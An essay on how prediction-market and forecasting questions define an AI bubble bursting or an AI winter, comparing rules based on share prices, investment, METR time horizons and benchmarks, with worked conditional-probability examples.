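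The creator of Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* wanted a rule that left no room for interpretation. If p(t) is the closing price on day t of a fund that holds seven giant technology companies, the bubble has popped when

(p(t) − p(t+s)) / p(t) ≥ 0.35

for some s of up to ten trading days. One critic objected that the price could halve a little too slowly and never count. The dot-com crash supports the critic, since even the Nasdaq's worst ten trading days, in April 2000, took off less than 30%. The critic proposed a 40% fall from any peak, with less than half of the loss recovered within a year. The creator replied that a "pop" means a sudden fall, which is fair, but a sudden fall that reverses within a month wouldn't affect anyone's research budget.

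*Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question submitted to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, defines a burst too loosely. It allows that a burst might not be clear for six to twelve months, but its threshold is a fall of 30% or more in shares "such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc.", with no starting date for the fall. Anthropic's shares also didn't trade publicly until November 2026.

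Combining several measures doesn't necessarily help. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* reproduces the rule for a contract on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, which resolves to yes if three of six events happen within 90 days. Three are falls in share prices: Nvidia down 50%, a fund of chip companies down 40%, or one of five hardware suppliers down 50%. These prices tend to move together, so a deep enough market fall could settle the contract without any change in spending. The other events are the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, a takeover of OpenAI (which could equally be a sign of success), and a fall in the rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, to $1 an hour. The rental price is the most informative measure because it depends directly on demand for compute. According to Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, it rose from about $1.70 in March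 2026 to about $2.75 in August, so it would have to drop by 64% to reach the trigger.

Very few forecasting questions concern a pause in AI progress. One is Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, which traders gave a 24% chance in September 2025. Its creator would answer yes if people took significant action to hold AI back and capabilities then seemed to stop increasing for at least 12 months. The pause would have to begin by the end of 2030 and be global, so the answer would be no if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic stopped work but other companies' systems kept improving.

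An investment bust wouldn't count either, even if it halted progress completely, because the pause has to be deliberate. A deliberate pause is only one kind of pause, so anyone who believes the 24% should put the chance of any 12-month pause at least that high. But the market's creator warned that judging the outcome would be subjective, and the estimate comes from only 54 people trading play money.

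A forecast can depend more on the rule for what counts as a winter than on any opinion about AI. In September 2024, Manifold's *Will one of these AI researchers claim we're in an AI winter before 2030?* stood at 65%. Grunewald had earlier given a 5% chance of a winter by 2030 in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, which defined a winter as a 50% fall in yearly investment. The two numbers are compatible, since one researcher on a list is much more likely to claim a winter than world investment is to halve.

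### An index that can't be read

An early forecasting question, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, June 2018), combined several signs of a winter into a single number. The 79 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, settled on a value of -0.632 for the end of 2021, and the result was -0.5.

The index's components are hard to find, and the two values mean little without them. Nobody can tell from -0.5 alone whether 2021 was a mild winter or a mild boom, or whether an error of 0.13 is small. Even a well-documented index that averaged funding and capabilities might barely move if funding fell sharply while capabilities rose sharply, which is the combination people now disagree about.

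Metaculus has also asked about single quantities, with clearer results. In November 2025, its forecasters expected yearly investment in AI companies to rise from $634 billion in 2025 to $1.91 trillion in 2032, in 2021 dollars. They expected the world's AI compute to equal 69.2 million H100 chips at the start of 2028, though only four people had answered that question.

The rules differ most in how they would treat the two cases where money and technology part ways.

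| Rule | Investment collapses, AI keeps improving | Investment holds, AI stalls |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 bet on revenue | Counts only if customers also stop paying | Counts only if customers stop paying |
| Headlines with lower share prices or venture funding | Probably counts | Counts only if investors react |
| A 35% price fall in ten trading days | Counts only if prices fall quickly | Counts only if prices fall quickly |
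| Three of six events within 90 days | Probably counts, through share prices | Counts only if investors react |
| A deliberate 12-month pause | Doesn't count | Counts only if someone intended it |
| A 50% fall in yearly investment | Counts | Doesn't count |

### Questions about money

The remedy is to ask one question about each quantity and give each its own threshold and minimum duration. For spending, a question might read:

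> P is the highest combined capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft report over any four consecutive quarters. Before the end of 2030, will their combined capital expenditure total less than P over eight later consecutive quarters?

Spending less than P over two years means averaging less than half of P a year. The question therefore keeps Grunewald's threshold but requires the fall to last two years, so a late delivery of chips couldn't make the answer yes. If the four companies' spending peaks at $740 billion in 2026, a combined total below $740 billion for 2027 and 2028 would make the answer yes.

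Amazon's total includes warehouses, and none of the totals includes data centers that neoclouds build with their own loans. Asking the same question about Nvidia's data center revenue would capture some of the spending these totals miss. If the answers differed, either the hyperscalers had shifted their spending or buyers had switched to other chips. A third question should cover the installed stock, which could keep growing during a bust.

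Percentages make better thresholds than prices or dollar amounts. Metaculus once asked whether Nvidia's shares would fall below $250 before the end of 2024. The shares traded below $250 for the whole second half of the year, but only because Nvidia had split each one into ten. Metaculus resolved the question as no, evidently adjusting for the split. The $8.5 billion threshold in Ellen's bet had a similar weakness, because Nvidia's sales soon grew so much that the figure became meaningless.

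Share prices need a separate question, and that question needs a control for falls in the wider market:

> Will a basket of ten named AI shares spend six straight months both at least 40% below its peak and at least 25% below its peak relative to an index of non-technology companies?

Suppose the AI shares fall by 40% and shares in the other companies fall by 15%. The AI shares are then worth 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, of their former value relative to the others. That is a relative fall of 29%, so it counts. If the others fell by 30%, the relative fall would be 14%, which would not count. The comparison group should exclude technology companies, because a few of them make up so much of the main American indexes that the AI shares would otherwise be compared partly with themselves.

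Some question writers rely on journalists for this control. In Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, a crash with an unrelated cause doesn't count unless the media explicitly tie it to worries about an AI bubble. One trader betting on yes expected reporters to make that connection after almost any large fall in technology shares. If so, the control would exclude few crashes. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* (2025) suggests requiring agreement from five named newspapers, or from 90% of financial experts in a survey. Either rule would be stricter but would still depend on opinion.

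The spending question doesn't need such a control. When Ellen was first looking for someone to bet with, a reader suggested calling the bet off if AI companies and the wider market crashed together. Ellen didn't want that, because he planned to use his winnings to organize opposition to weakened AI companies, and it didn't matter to him why they were weak. A laboratory that can't afford chips is in the same position whether a recession or disappointment with AI caused the shortfall. The cause matters when someone wants to treat the bust as evidence about the technology.

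### Questions about capability

For capability, the time horizon is the most convenient measure:

> At the end of a two-year period, is the longest 50% time horizon that METR estimates for any publicly available model less than four times what it was at the start?

Growing fourfold in two years means doubling every 12 months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years, and at the older one of 7 months, about elevenfold. The threshold is therefore far below any trend METR has reported, but well above a complete halt.

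The exact cutoff for a stall still matters. If spending halved, as in the earlier example, horizons that had been doubling every 7 months would grow only 2.5-fold in two years, which counts as a stall. Horizons that had been doubling every 3.6 months would still grow almost sixfold, which doesn't count. Forecasters can avoid relying on one cutoff by also giving probabilities for growth of less than twofold and less than tenfold.

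A question about the effects of a bust also needs a delay, because Todd expected them to lag by a couple of years. Its two-year period could begin a year after spending peaks. If spending peaks in 2026, the spending question would resolve at the end of 2028 and the capability question at the end of 2029, so 2027 would be too early to conclude that AI had survived the bust.

### Tests that run out

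A capability question can also give a false alarm because the test has become too easy. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection prepared for the foundation Open Philanthropy, includes a question on whether progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, will stall for at least four years before a model scores 100%. It suggests defining a stall as an improvement of less than 2% in the best score.

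A model that already scores 97% has almost no room to improve. MMLU's answer key also contains mistakes, so even a model that knew every correct answer would score below 100%. Under this rule, AI could enter a "stall" just because models were already near the test's maximum score. The paper also warns that GPT-4 might have seen some test questions during training, which would make the early scores too high and later progress look too slow.

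Any test with a maximum score eventually has this problem. According to Manifold's questions about AI in 2026, the best scores in December 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, were 40.7% on the first three levels and 18.8% on the fourth. The first score can double only once before it reaches the maximum, and the second only twice. The same questions also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on a scale with no fixed maximum. The leading model scored 154 at the time. Such an index stays useful longer than a single test, but it needs a steady supply of hard new tests. METR's time horizons have no maximum in principle, but measuring them requires increasingly long tasks.

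The question should be voided, rather than resolved as a stall, if the best model succeeds at more than 90% of the tasks. When METR changes its tasks, it should run an older model on the new ones, so that a harder or easier set isn't mistaken for a change in the models. For questions that no simple measure can settle, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" of people who agree to study the evidence and give a judgment. Such a council could also decide the question if METR ran out of money, which could plausibly happen in a bust.

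It would also make sense to ask a second capability question about work that calls for judgment, on which models have done worse. If horizons kept growing only on tasks that a computer can mark, people on both sides could find support for their view, so it would help to have separate results for the two kinds of task. Limiting the questions to publicly available models also has a drawback, because a laboratory short of chips might keep its best model for its own researchers, which would look like a stall from outside.

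### Connecting the questions

To estimate how strongly a bust and a stall are linked, forecasters need conditional questions as well as separate ones. They need to ask how likely a stall is if there is a bust, and how likely it is if there isn't. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to link questions about AI risk in this way, and chose the questions whose answers would be most informative about the outcome they cared about.

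Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones. The Metaculus question about Nvidia's shares was one of a pair. Forecasters estimated the chance that the shares would fall below $250 if a language model was behind a cyberattack, virus or worm before 2025, and the chance if none was. They gave 1% in both cases, so they thought such an attack would make no noticeable difference to the price. No attack met the criteria, so Metaculus scored the second forecast and annulled the first.

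Likewise, if spending collapses, nobody will be able to check the forecasts that assumed no bust. Forecasters could get more practice by asking about single branches of AI as well as the whole field. Funding for a single branch drops by more than half fairly often, so they could ask after each such drop whether the technology slowed down, and build up a record before the question about the whole field is resolved.

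A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. A bust could slow the technology, a disappointing technology could cause a bust, or a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips and cause both.

### One forecast, four probabilities of winter

A forecaster can work out the probability of every version of an AI winter from the chance of a bust and two conditional forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that over the next few years there is a 40% chance of a bust, a 25% chance of a stall if there is a bust, and a 5% chance of a stall if there isn't.

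| | Stall | No stall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bust | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| No bust | 3% | 57% | 60% |
| Total | 13% | 87% | 100% |

The top left figure is 40% × 25%, and the one below it is 60% × 5%. The probability of a "winter" depends on what the word means.

| Meaning of "winter" | Probability |
|---|---|
| A bust, whatever happens to the technology | 40% |
| A stall, whatever happens to the money | 13% |
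| Both | 10% |
| Either | 43% |

One person could honestly report any of these four numbers without changing their beliefs. A reader who sees "43% chance of an AI winter" in one place and "10%" in another might wrongly assume a serious disagreement about AI.

A single forecast for "a bust or a stall" can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of a bust at 40% and the chance of a stall without a bust at 5%. The first thinks a bust would not affect the technology, so the chance of a stall after a bust is also 5%. The second puts it at 60%. Both give 43% for "a bust or a stall", but the first puts the overall chance of a stall at 5% and the second at 27%. People who care about how fast AI will improve should ask for separate forecasts of a stall with and without a bust, because these two forecasters disagree only about the chance of a stall after a bust.

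### What news of a bust reveals

In the example, the chance of a stall is 13% before anyone knows whether there will be a bust. If a bust comes, it rises to 25%. If the period ends without one, it falls to 5%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must come back to the starting point:

0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 5% = 13%

In October 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, suspected that AI was in a bubble. The user asked readers whether they would still expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon if the bubble burst, AGI being AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. One reply made the same point about symmetry without the arithmetic, arguing that if a crash is a reason to expect AGI later, rapid market growth must be a reason to expect it sooner.

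The same reply gave two reasons why a bust might matter. Research needs money, so losing it would slow the work. Market prices might also reflect how promising the technology is, and a crash could mean that investors had noticed something wrong. The writer gave the second reason less weight, since a bubble could burst over export restrictions on rare metals or one struggling company's decision to stop developing language models. To judge capability, the writer was inclined to trust direct evidence about the models more than the market.

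These two reasons explain why the cause of a bust matters. Suppose that half of the 40% chance of a bust comes from high interest rates and half from disappointment with AI. After a bust caused by interest rates, the chance of a stall is 15%, because laboratories have less money but nothing new has been learned about their models. After a bust caused by disappointment, it is 35%, because both reasons apply. The two causes are equally likely, so the average is still 25%.

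News of an interest-rate bust then raises the chance of a stall only from 13% to 15%, even though laboratories would lose much of their compute. The increase is small because the 13% already allows for the possibility of a bust. The damage is clearer in comparison with a world without a bust, where the chance is 5%.

Busts rarely have one cause. In the autumn of 2026, higher interest rates and the American elections mattered alongside OpenAI's flat revenue, so a forecaster would have to judge how much each contributed before deciding how far to change the estimate. Even the flat revenue is ambiguous, since customers may have moved to a cheaper rival whose models are just as good.

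Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, wanted a much larger change of mind. Bouchard hoped that a burst bubble would lead to the kind of soul-searching in effective altruism that followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. A reply to the post questioned whether share prices depend on AGI. Models that made most office workers much more productive could be enormously valuable without being able to replace them. If investors were paying for that productivity, a crash would show that they now expect less profit from useful tools, which would be little evidence about whether AGI is close.

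Bouchard's position makes more sense for someone who expected AGI soon partly because investors were spending so much. That person should revise their forecast when investors pull back, but someone who relied on test results has much less reason to.

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in four years if there is no stall and in eight years if there is. Before any news, the average is about 4.5 years. A bust of unknown cause raises it to 5 years, which makes the expected date about six months later. A bust caused by interest rates moves the date by one month, and a bust caused by disappointment moves it by nearly eleven. Someone who thinks a bust brings a 60% chance of a stall would move the date by about 16 months.

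The models' results in the following year would then matter more than the market did. Because of the delay, they might keep improving on trend for that year even if a stall is coming. Say the chance of this is 50% if a stall is on the way and 90% if it isn't. If the forecaster starts from the 25% that follows a bust, a year of normal progress lowers the chance of a stall to

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 16%

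A year of clearly slower progress raises the probability to about 63%, because few forecasters would expect such a slowdown so soon unless something had gone wrong.
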